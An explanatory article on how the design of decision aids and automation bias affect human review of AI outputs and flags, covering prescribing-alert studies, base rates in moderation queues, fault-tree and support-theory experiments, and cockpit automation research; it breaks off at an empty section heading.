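# How the design of decision aids and automation bias shape human review of AI outputs and flags

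## Decision aids, flags and the people who review them

A decision aid is a checklist, flowchart, score or AI system that gives a person questions, options or advice for a decision. Hospitals use these aids to suggest diagnoses, emergency lines use them to sort callers, and online platforms use them to flag dangerous messages. The reviewer is the person who must accept, change or reject the aid's output. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing the outputs of AI tools. It cautions that this arrangement assumes people will review effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. How well people review depends partly on their knowledge and attention, and partly on the aid's design.

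### The parts of a decision aid

When a junior doctor admits a patient to a ward, they may enter the patient's medicines into an electronic prescribing system. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 senior medical students a simulated version. When the software detected a problem with a prescription, it showed an alert with a general warning followed by the details. The student could remove the medicine or override the alert by giving a reason, and could open a standard drug reference at any point. If no alert appeared, the prescription went through.

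A decision aid's questions are the facts it collects. For prescribing software, these are typically the patient's allergies, illnesses and other medicines. Its branches are the possibilities it contains, such as a dangerous interaction between two drugs, an excessive dose or a duplicate prescription. An omitted branch is a real possibility that the aid does not list or ask about. For example, software with no field for herbal remedies cannot raise an alert about St John's wort. Omitted branches were the subject of a 1978 experiment on a car that will not start.

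The threshold is the score, or the set of criteria, at which the aid flags a case or someone acts on it. A hospital might show alerts only for serious drug interactions. The default path is what happens when no rule matches or the reviewer does nothing. In this example, the patient gets the medicine. The last element is the advice itself, which here is the text of the alert. Designers and managers settle all of these before the doctor opens the patient's record.

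### Checking an output and checking a flag

Some reviewers check a system's outputs, such as a doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis but still has the patient and the record, and can look for whatever the system overlooked. Other reviewers check flags, which an automated system uses to mark cases as needing a person's attention. In many workplaces, people see only the flagged cases. The medical students' task was somewhere between the two, since the alerts were flags but the students could still see the full list of medicines.

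*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), a study of the social network Bluesky, notes that content moderators usually look only at posts that users have reported or software has surfaced. In a random sample of posts, the study's annotators judged 27 to be harmful. The platform had labelled six of them, all automatically. The annotators disagreed substantially over categories such as rudeness, so the count of 27 is uncertain, but whatever the exact number, moderators' skill cannot affect what happens to a post that nobody reports and no software surfaces.

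### Automation bias and the errors around it

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. The idea comes from aviation research of the 1990s, which divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds, and later work has kept that division.

An omission error means missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. For example, prescribing software fails to warn that two medicines interact, and a doctor who would otherwise have looked them up signs the prescription. A commission error means following an aid's wrong advice, as when the software warns against a safe antibiotic and the doctor strikes it off. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting an aid's correct advice. If the software correctly warns of an allergy and the doctor overrides the alert, the patient receives the drug. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026)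 call rejecting correct advice "algorithm aversion" in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how army cadets and civilians identify military aircraft.

A reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot make an omission error on an unflagged one. Such a miss is due to the detector and whoever set its threshold.

Each of these definitions requires knowing whether the aid was right, which organisations' records often leave out. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, and that repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit that extends to true alerts. An override may reflect under-reliance, but according to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, it may equally reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical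 decision. Without a check on the individual alerts, a high override rate could be due to negligent doctors or bad software.

High acceptance is just as ambiguous. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 95 are right, and the reviewer accepts 95. The reviewer may have rejected exactly the five wrong answers, or may have rejected five right ones and accepted all five wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, makes the general point that agreement with the system does not show whether the person was right to agree or how the advice affected the decision.

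### Rare events and the queue they produce

Three measures describe how well a detector sorts cases, and they apply equally to a human reviewer. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it catches. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it lets pass. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. It depends on both the detector and how common true cases are, so it can be low even for a very good detector when true cases are rare.

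Suppose 100 of a million chatbot conversations are dangerous. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value is 90 divided by 1,090, or about 8%. In general, where *p* is the share of all cases that are true:

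positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

If half the conversations in the test set were dangerous, 99.9% of the same detector's flags would be true. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial service for detecting harmful text, warns that results on a balanced test set are a poor guide to how many false flags a moderator will face when harm is rare. For half the flags in the example to be true at the same sensitivity, the detector would have to cut its false flags from about 1,000 to 90, which requires a specificity of roughly 99.99%.

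Raising the threshold for flagging is the easier way to reduce false alarms in the review queue, though it usually misses some true cases. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind the mental-health chatbot Ash, ran an AI judge four times on each of 20,000 real conversations to look for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians then read the flagged conversations that the product's own safety classifier had not already detected. In the first batch, which required a flag in at least one of the four runs, they confirmed 45 of 276 conversations (16%). In the second, which required at least three flags, they confirmed 35 of 68 (51%). The batches came from different months, so the threshold may not account for the whole rise.

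Neither figure measures how many cases the judge missed. Estimating that requires people to read conversations chosen without regard to the flags. Clinicians in the same study read 600 such conversations, without knowing how the judge had rated them, and found six with relevant content. The judge had flagged all six, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. The rarer the danger, the more conversations people have to read. In the worked example, only one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, so a random sample of 600 would most likely contain none. The ten misses are rarer still, at about one in 100,000 unflagged conversations.

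About eleven in every twelve of the 1,090 flags are harmless. A reviewer who dismissed them all unread would be right 92% of the time but would miss all 90 dangerous conversations. Some leaning towards "harmless" is reasonable, because the evidence in a conversation has to outweigh starting odds of eleven to one. How far to lean also depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

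In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in an image. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were much more willing to answer "absent" when targets were rare than when about half the images contained one. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change, but they required more evidence before answering "present". Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the pooled estimate may be too high, but the direction of the shift is consistent.

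The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because a long run of correct "absent" answers confirmed that targets were scarce. In some tasks without feedback, people instead widen the category. As blue dots become rare, for example, they begin to count purplish ones as blue. Expertise does not seem to reverse the pattern. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) found that when abnormal cells were rare and feedback was available, both medical professionals and novices became more cautious about calling a blood cell abnormal, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, rarity had little or no effect on either group.

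This finding may not carry over fully to a queue of flagged conversations. Reading a conversation is not visual search, and a reviewer seldom learns how a dismissed case turned out, which might weaken or even reverse the shift. But Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who already knew that targets were rare became more cautious without any feedback, and a reviewer who has spent weeks on such a queue probably knows roughly what proportion of cases are targets.

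Reviewers also adjust to the errors a detector makes. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, distinguish acting on an alarm from trusting that no alarm means no problem. False alarms weaken the first, and misses weaken the second. The evidence on false alarms is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers responded to warnings at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms.

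### What a study needs to show automation bias

A doctor who signs off on a wrong AI diagnosis may have followed the AI, or may have been about to make the same mistake alone. To distinguish these possibilities, a study needs the same cases judged with no aid, with a correct aid and with a wrong aid. Lyell and colleagues included all three conditions and randomly assigned scenarios to them. Each scenario contained one genuine prescribing error.

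| Condition | Students missed the real error | Students left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct aid | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong aid | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students missed almost half the errors with no software and 77.8% with the wrong aid, so only about 29 percentage points can be attributed to the wrong aid. The correct aid reduced the share missed by about 41 points. The wrong aid missed the real error and also raised a false alert about another medicine, and that alert may have drawn attention away from the error.

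If a study doesn't also test reviewers without the AI, any mistake they share with it can look like the result of following its advice. Suppose an AI gives wrong answers on 100 slides and a pathologist gives the same wrong answers on 80 of them. If the pathologist would have made the same mistake on 70 of those 80 without the AI, the advice changed only ten answers, not 80. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows this kind of comparison, because eight pathologists read the same 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Even then, a count of answers that went from right to wrong may overstate the AI's effect, since a pathologist can change an answer after four weeks for no particular reason. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 7% for pathologists'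 correct estimates that gave way to wrong AI advice two weeks later, which may be too high for the same reason.

People can decide differently when an aid declines to answer than when they have no aid. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) compared 259 clinicians' treatment decisions without AI, with AI, and with AI that withheld its doubtful predictions and showed a message deferring to the clinician. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy from 62% to 50%. Withholding them recovered part of the loss, but clinicians who saw the message left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they had without AI. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to the differences.

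Without a condition in which the aid is wrong, a study can show only whether the aid helps on balance. In the trial by Guo and colleagues, pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the AI, but these figures average over all cases, including those where the AI was wrong. The average could rise by the same amount whether the pathologists caught most of the AI's mistakes or none of them.

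A study needs a correct-aid condition to detect under-reliance, but this condition is easy to leave out because correct advice seems harmless. A reviewer who ignores every output will do exactly as well with a wrong aid as with none. If a study tested only wrong advice, its results would show no automation bias in this reviewer and would not reveal that the reviewer also ignores correct advice.

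## A fault tree with missing branches

A decision aid can mislead a reviewer by leaving something out, even when all of its advice is right. For example, a doctor who relies on prescribing software with no field for herbal remedies may not think to ask about them. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when a diagram of possible causes is incomplete, and how much they allow for the missing causes.

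Engineers draw fault trees to work out how a system might fail. As Andrews and Lunt explain in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, a fault tree represents the causes of a particular system failure in terms of component failures. Engineers can use it to find the smallest combinations of component failures that would bring the system down, and to calculate how probable or frequent the system failure is. These calculations cover only the causes in the tree, so if an engineer forgets one, the calculated probability will usually be too low.

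### The car that would not start

The 1978 experiments used fault trees for a car that does not start. The full tree had seven main branches: insufficient battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". Each branch listed more specific causes. Other versions had between four and eight main branches.

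The participants included students and experienced garage mechanics. They imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Some mechanics worked from the full tree, and others from a tree without three of the main branches.

Removing a branch from a fault tree does not make the fault rarer. Cases from the missing branch should therefore move to the catch-all, "all other problems", and the estimates for the remaining branches should stay the same. In the following example, with invented figures, the short tree omits the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, which account for 30 cases in the full tree. The catch-all should therefore rise from 10 to 40.

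| Branch | Full tree | Short tree, full adjustment | Short tree, half the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 30 | 30 | 37.5 |
| Starting system | 15 | not shown | not shown |
| Ignition system | 10 | not shown | not shown |
| Fuel system | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Other engine problems | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Vandalism | 5 | not shown | not shown |
| All other problems | 10 | 40 | 25 |

The last column resembles what the mechanics did. They raised their estimate for the catch-all branch by only about half as much as they should have, and assigned the remaining cases to the branches they could see. People who were not mechanics adjusted even less. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that people were quite insensitive to what a tree left out.

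The experiment measures whether people's estimates were consistent with those of people who saw the full tree, not whether they were accurate. Checking accuracy would require records of why cars actually fail to start. Without those records, we can't rule out that the full tree led people to overestimate vandalism, for example, and that the short tree corrected the error by accident. The experiment does show that two groups gave incompatible answers about the same cars because they had seen different diagrams.

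Fischhoff and colleagues also varied the trees without removing anything. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects on people's estimates. Splitting one branch into two had a clearer effect. People gave the two parts together more importance than the original branch. A designer could therefore make fuel problems look more common by giving the fuel tank and the fuel pump separate branches, even though every statement in the tree would still be true.

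### Support theory

Sixteen years later the psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a formal account of such results. In standard probability theory, an event has the same probability however someone describes it. In support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions, which the theory calls hypotheses. Each hypothesis A has a support value s(A), which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

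P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

The second assumption concerns how support changes when someone spells out the contents of a category, which the theory calls unpacking. Suppose that category H consists of two parts, H₁ and H₂, that do not overlap. Then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

A vague description has no more support than one that lists its parts, and that list has no more support than the parts receive in total when people judge them separately. For example, "homicide" may have less support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", although both cover the same deaths.

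In the car experiments, adding detail under a branch resembles the step from s(H) to s(H₁ or H₂) in the first inequality, and splitting the branch resembles the step from there to s(H₁) + s(H₂) in the second. The theory is compatible with the small effect of detail and the larger effect of splitting, but it did not require them to differ in size, because either step could be zero. Some later experiments did not support the first inequality, particularly those that spelled out only unlikely members of a category.

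The theory also shows how a catch-all loses weight. Let L be the total support for the listed causes, and U the total support that the unlisted causes would have if the tree named them. Inside the catch-all they keep only a fraction of that support, *w*, which lies between 0 and 1. The judged share of the catch-all is then

*w*U ÷ (L + *w*U)

In the invented example, the visible branches have a support of 60, and everything in the catch-all would have 40 if listed. With no discount, *w* is 1 and the catch-all gets 40 ÷ 100, or 40%. If *w* is 0.5, it gets 20 ÷ 80, or 25%, as in the last column of the table. The visible branches then rise from 60% to 75% without any new evidence for them.

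### Doctors and unlisted diagnoses

The same thing happens when doctors estimate the chances of different diagnoses. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Her last normal period was four weeks earlier. Half the doctors, chosen at random, estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All knew that the patient had only one condition and that their estimates should add up to 100%.

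The short list left out appendicitis, although pain in the lower right abdomen is a classic sign of it. Doctors who saw this list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. The long list named some of the diagnoses that "none of the above" had covered, and doctors who saw it gave those diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

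Doctors who saw the long list gave the possibilities other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy about 2.2 times as much probability as those two diagnoses (69 ÷ 31). Doctors who saw the short list gave both sets of diagnoses equal probability. They therefore gave the unlisted illnesses about 45% of the weight that those illnesses received when most of them were named. The doctors may have discounted unlisted illnesses even more than this, because the long list also ended in a "none of the above" that they may have underweighted.

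The simple formula is less accurate at predicting where the lost probability went. If a discount on the catch-all were the only difference, both listed diagnoses should have risen in the same proportion, to about 26% for gastroenteritis and 24% for ectopic pregnancy. Instead, gastroenteritis almost doubled, while ectopic pregnancy must have risen from 15% to an average of about 19%, since the estimates had to add up to 100%. With about 30 doctors in each group, some of this could be chance. Doctors may also see appendicitis as a closer alternative to gastroenteritis than to ectopic pregnancy.

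Every doctor in this experiment had a list, so the results cannot show whether a short list is worse than no list. Someone deciding whether to introduce an aid would need that comparison.

### Competing explanations

Psychologists have disagreed about why people assign too little probability to the catch-all branch. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility.

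According to the availability explanation, people do not think of the missing causes. Someone who sees no starting-system branch may never think of the starter motor, and so would not raise their estimate for the catch-all branch to include it.

It can be ambiguous which branch a cause belongs to. If the tree has no better place for a faulty starter motor, a driver who thinks of that cause might put it under "battery", since both are electrical. The catch-all then stays low even though the driver has forgotten nothing. If many people do this, the calculation in the table is also too strict, because it assumes that "battery" means the same thing in both trees.

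Credibility concerns what people infer from the tree itself. If an expert appears to have drawn it, a reader may reasonably assume that the expert included the common faults and left out the rare ones. It would then be sensible to give the catch-all a low estimate, and the mistake would be trusting a tree from which the experimenters had removed branches.

To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the story accompanying the tree and separately observed which causes people came up with for the fault. This observation matters because estimates alone cannot show whether a person never thought of the starter motor or put it under another branch.

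Forgetting cannot fully explain the discount, which also appears when there is nothing to forget. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician estimated the probability of one randomly assigned outcome out of four.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dying during this admission | 14% |
| Surviving admission but dying within a year | 26% |
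| Living more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Surviving more than ten years | 69% |

The outcomes cover the patient's whole future, so the estimates should add up to about 100%. They added up to 164%, with a 95% confidence interval from 134% to 194%. No physician could have overlooked the possibility that a patient would live for five years, so Redelmeier and colleagues attributed the result to attention. They reasoned that naming one period made it stand out from the others, which were left unspecified.

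Support theory predicts a total above 100% in this situation. Suppose four outcomes have equal support of 1, and a physician discounts the three unnamed ones by half. Each outcome, when named, then gets 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four estimates total 160%. With only two outcomes, both explicit, the estimates total 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues checked this with 149 medical students in Toronto, asking half for the probability that a patient would survive his hospital stay and half for the probability that the same patient would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, so people do not simply overestimate whatever they are asked about.

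The figures for both the car and the heart attack also fit a simpler explanation: people start by giving every option an equal share, then adjust too little. Each branch would start at about 14% in a seven-branch tree and 25% in a four-branch tree. The catch-all would therefore start 11 points higher in the short tree whichever branches were missing, even if the missing ones accounted for most breakdowns. Splitting one of seven branches would raise its starting share from one seventh to two eighths, while adding detail underneath it would leave its share unchanged. The pattern of results from 1978 is consistent with this explanation.

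In a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, the wording of a question changed how many possibilities people divided the probability between. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities, and so a starting estimate of one half. Asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven, and so a starting estimate of one seventh. People's judgements leaned towards these starting estimates. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated the study as a registered report, a format in which journals review the plan before the researchers collect data. The results supported the effect but showed that it depended more on context than expected.

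Equal shares could also explain the heart attack estimates. A physician who starts at 50% for each outcome, because it either happens or doesn't, and then moves about a third of the way towards a consistent set of probabilities would give estimates that add up to close to 164%. But this explanation fits less well with an experiment that kept the number of options the same and changed only the evidence.

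In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), 115 students and staff at Stanford estimated, in separate questions, the probability that an imaginary student had each of four social science majors. They knew that the student had one of the four majors and knew one course the student had taken. For all but seven participants, the estimates totalled more than 100%.

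The totals were higher for a course typical among social science students, such as statistics, than for an unusual one, such as modern physics. A typical course was good evidence for all four majors, but people apparently noticed how well it fitted the major in the question and neglected how well it fitted the other three. If they had only started from equal shares and adjusted by a fixed fraction, the totals would have been the same for every course.

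Koehler and colleagues described this by letting the discount depend on the evidence for the named option:

*w* = 1 − *b* × s(A)

where *b* is a positive constant. The stronger the case for A, the less people consider the alternatives one by one, and the smaller *w* becomes. In the example with four equal options, a *w* of 0.8 gives each option about 29%, for a total of 118%, while a *w* of 0.5 gives the total of 160%. If this carries over to decision aids, people will neglect an omitted branch most when a listed one fits the case well. A patient whose symptoms fit both a listed and an unlisted illness is just such a case, and so is one for whom software suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

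A further objection is that a physician might take the question itself as a hint, assuming that nobody would ask about surviving for ten years unless it were likely. Redelmeier and colleagues accepted that such beliefs may contribute. But the Tel Aviv physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, and the discount had appeared in earlier, non-medical experiments where participants knew that the experimenters had picked the option at random. A clinician using a real aid has better grounds for treating the list as a hint, because someone chose its contents on purpose.

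These experiments make a single explanation unlikely. Failing to recall causes could matter a great deal for cars, because an ordinary driver knows few of the possible faults, but it cannot explain the judgements about the heart attack patient or the four majors. Uncertainty about the categories could affect judgements about a fault tree, but is unlikely to affect those about a list of majors. A tendency to divide probability equally among the branches explains much of what happens when their number changes, but not the effect of stronger evidence.

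### Expertise and longer lists

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compared people with more and less knowledge of the system in a fault tree. Those who knew more were more accurate and less affected by the missing branches, but they still did not fully adjust for them. This matches the 1978 result for mechanics, so the basic finding does not rest on a single set of experiments.

Several causes would explain why experience helps only partly. A mechanic can easily remember that starter motors fail, so experience should mainly reduce forgetting. It does less to counter the tendency to favor options that are named, as the Tel Aviv physicians showed.

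To reduce this effect, Redelmeier and colleagues recommended that clinicians break broad categories into specific possibilities and compare them at a similar level of detail, instead of weighing one specific diagnosis against "something else". They acknowledged that there is no simple way to eliminate the effect. Someone still has to think of the other possibilities, and a reviewer with little training may be unable to.

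A designer can do some of this work in advance, but lengthening the list also changes people's estimates. If the designer gives three rare illnesses a line each and groups the common ones together, reviewers may overestimate the rare ones. No layout is neutral, and to choose a sensible one, the designer would need data on how often each cause occurs, so that the number and size of the branches roughly match reality.

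### From estimates to decisions

The participants in the car experiments distributed 100 imaginary breakdowns among branches but did not have to repair anything. A mechanic with a real car can try to start it. If the engine does not turn over, the mechanic may think of the starter motor even if the tree omits it. The mechanic can also test the battery and rule it out if it is fully charged, so a poor initial estimate may waste only a few minutes.

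Underestimating the catch-all does not necessarily change the order of the tests either. In the invented example, the battery is the most common specific fault in both trees, so a mechanic would check it first with either one. A mechanic cannot test for "all other problems". The omission matters once the mechanic has ruled out every listed cause, or if they stop at the first one that seems to fit.

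Redelmeier and colleagues tested a more realistic decision with 148 medical students in Toronto. The students read about a 43-year-old woman with a fever and a headache. She took steroids for lupus, an autoimmune disease, but she did not look sick and had tenderness over her sinuses. Some students read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". Others read a longer version that added four more serious possibilities, among them an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. Of the students who read the shorter version, 20% recommended a CT scan of the head, compared with 32% of those who read the longer one.

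The medical facts were identical, so the list alone changed what some students would do. But it is not clear which group chose better. Steroids can make serious infections more likely, which is a reason to scan, but most headaches with tender sinuses do not need a scan. The longer list also consisted mostly of frightening diagnoses, and the students may have responded to how serious these were without thinking them more likely.

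The students also worked from a written case, so they could not examine the patient again, ask how the headache began or call a colleague, and nobody was harmed if they chose wrongly. In practice, these opportunities could make an omission easier to notice, while time pressure and a long queue could make it harder. The opportunities also vary by job. A doctor at the bedside can ask a question that the list lacks, whereas a call handler in telephone triage depends much more on the questions the software supplies.

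## Flight simulators and the first experiments on automation bias

A pilot can notice what a computer leaves out more easily than a call handler can, because the cockpit instruments show much of the same information. If a warning system misses a fault, a gauge may still show it. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied whether people check those instruments when a computer is helping them. They called the problem they found automation bias.

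### The cockpit problem

Airlines and safety agencies automated cockpits largely because so many accidents involved human error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five of the group's studies, describes flight computers that calculated fuel-efficient routes, navigated, detected faults and flew the aircraft, which turned much of the crew's work into monitoring.

Crews sometimes monitored automated systems poorly. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* lists a fatal crash in which the crew became absorbed in an apparent landing-gear fault. A light force on the control wheel had disengaged the system that held altitude, and nobody heard the altitude warning. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine while the autopilot was flying. The autopilot compensated until it reached its control limits, and when the captain disengaged it, the aircraft went into an unusual attitude.

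Accident reports like these offer no comparison with a crew flying without the automation, so the researchers turned to experiments.

### Students in a simulated flight

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published such an experiment in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with a symbol for their aircraft. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. After ten seconds in the red, a gauge returned to normal whether or not the student had reacted.

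Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The eight flights included 100 events. The aid prompted correctly on 88, gave no prompt on six, and made a recommendation that conflicted with the gauges or map on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake but the other instruments were always right. The control group flew without the aid.

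| Average per student | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid prompted correctly | 88 | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 noticed | 5.8 noticed |
| Aid prompted wrongly | 6 | 2.1 wrong prompts not followed | no prompt to follow |
| Overall score | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while the control group missed 3% of the same events. These misses are omission errors, and because both groups faced the same events, the difference of 38 percentage points is due to the aid. The researchers counted any response as noticing the event, even a press of the wrong button, so the control group noticed 97% of the events but may have responded correctly to fewer.

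The commission errors are harder to interpret. Students followed 65% of the wrong prompts, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. The control group received no prompts, so the experiment has no baseline for these figures.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events, which outweighed the roughly two extra events they missed and the four wrong prompts they followed. The real advantage may have been larger, because the control group's average total is possible only if those students received full marks for the six events with wrong prompts.

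The students caught some of the aid's mistakes, but they also responded wrongly, or not at all, to some of its correct prompts. The two roughly cancelled out, so the average score was almost exactly the 88 that a student would have scored by obeying the aid without ever looking at the instruments.

### Pilots and the false engine fire

Undergraduates may not have the habit of scanning instruments, so the group also tested professional pilots. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. On the way, the engine-monitoring system falsely indicated an engine fire. While preparing, the pilots had been reminded that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

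Nearly all of them shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, also found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Interviewing reviewers is therefore a poor way to find out whether they checked.

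The trial had no group of pilots without the automated warning, so it can't show how many would have shut down an engine after a false alarm of another kind. Aviation Today cites a separate study that did compare equipment. Of the crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition, 75% shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists. The equipment clearly affected what crews did, though shutting down an engine is not always a mistake.

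### Accountability, training and a second crew member

Mosier and colleagues tried to reduce automation bias by holding pilots responsible for their decisions, but this had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same association in students and commercial pilots. The researchers could not assign this feeling at random, so the association may arise because conscientious people both feel more accountable and check more. Merely telling reviewers that they are responsible is closer to the intervention that had no significant effect.

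A further experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students, tested the effects of a second crew member, training and an on-screen reminder. Half the crews had one student and half had two. In the two-person crews, both students were responsible for watching the instruments, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do. Every crew's aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong prompts.

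On average, crews missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong prompts. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either figure. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both should miss the same one only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). With 48 crews of each size, the experiment should have been able to detect an improvement that large. The co-pilots may have been too busy with arithmetic, or both students may have relied on the aid and missed the same events. The group also studied two-person crews of professional pilots, who made the same kinds of errors, but that study had no single pilots for comparison.

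Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every prompt, and this had no effect either. The training did have some effect. Some students learned only that they could check the aid's prompts, others learned that they must, and a third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong prompts followed (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| Students may check | 3.84 |
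| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Students must check, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

The group that received the explanation followed significantly fewer wrong prompts than either of the other groups, but still followed 43% of them. The explanation did not reduce omission errors, possibly because avoiding them requires watching the instruments all the time, whereas a wrong prompt gives a person a specific moment to check. Awareness was also an unreliable defence in a later trial, in which doctors with AI-literacy training still followed wrong suggestions from ChatGPT.

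### Why people stop looking

Three explanations for automation bias recur in this research, and Parasuraman and Manzey repeated them in their 2010 review. People tend to avoid mental effort, and when a computer monitors the instruments, it is easy for them to stop doing so themselves. They may also treat the computer as an authority that knows better than they do. Finally, they may share responsibility with it as they would with a colleague, and so monitor less carefully, just as people clap less loudly in a group than alone.

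The students' answers to a questionnaire fit the third explanation. Those who felt that the aid had let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, as did those who believed that it made their responses more accurate. But the students answered after the flights, so those who had relied heavily on the aid might have agreed with these statements to justify their reliance.

Skitka tested the second explanation more directly by asking whether people who follow a wrong prompt have seen the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or have never looked. In one written scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer recommended shutting down one engine, but the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students made 18 choices as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow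 the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable.

Scenarios about a car and a nuclear power station gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people do not discount the instruments once they have seen them, and that commission errors, like omission errors, come mainly from failing to look. This is encouraging because designers can make other evidence more prominent but would struggle to change how much people believe it.

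However, the scenarios do not rule out the computer's perceived authority as a cause. They showed the students both readings and stated how reliable each one was, which a real cockpit does not do. People who see the computer as an expert may feel no need to look at the gauges at all.

The scenarios also showed a preference for acting over doing nothing. In the nuclear scenario, students leaned towards the computer when it recommended shutting down the reactor (0.36) and towards the gauges when the gauges indicated a shutdown (−0.38). The preference was stronger when a mistaken decision to do nothing could release radioactivity. Some of the commission errors in the flight experiments may therefore have had little to do with automation, because the wrong prompts usually recommended an action. The false fire warning also called for action, and a pilot might well prefer an unnecessary shutdown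 to the risk of an engine fire.

### When relying on the aid is rational

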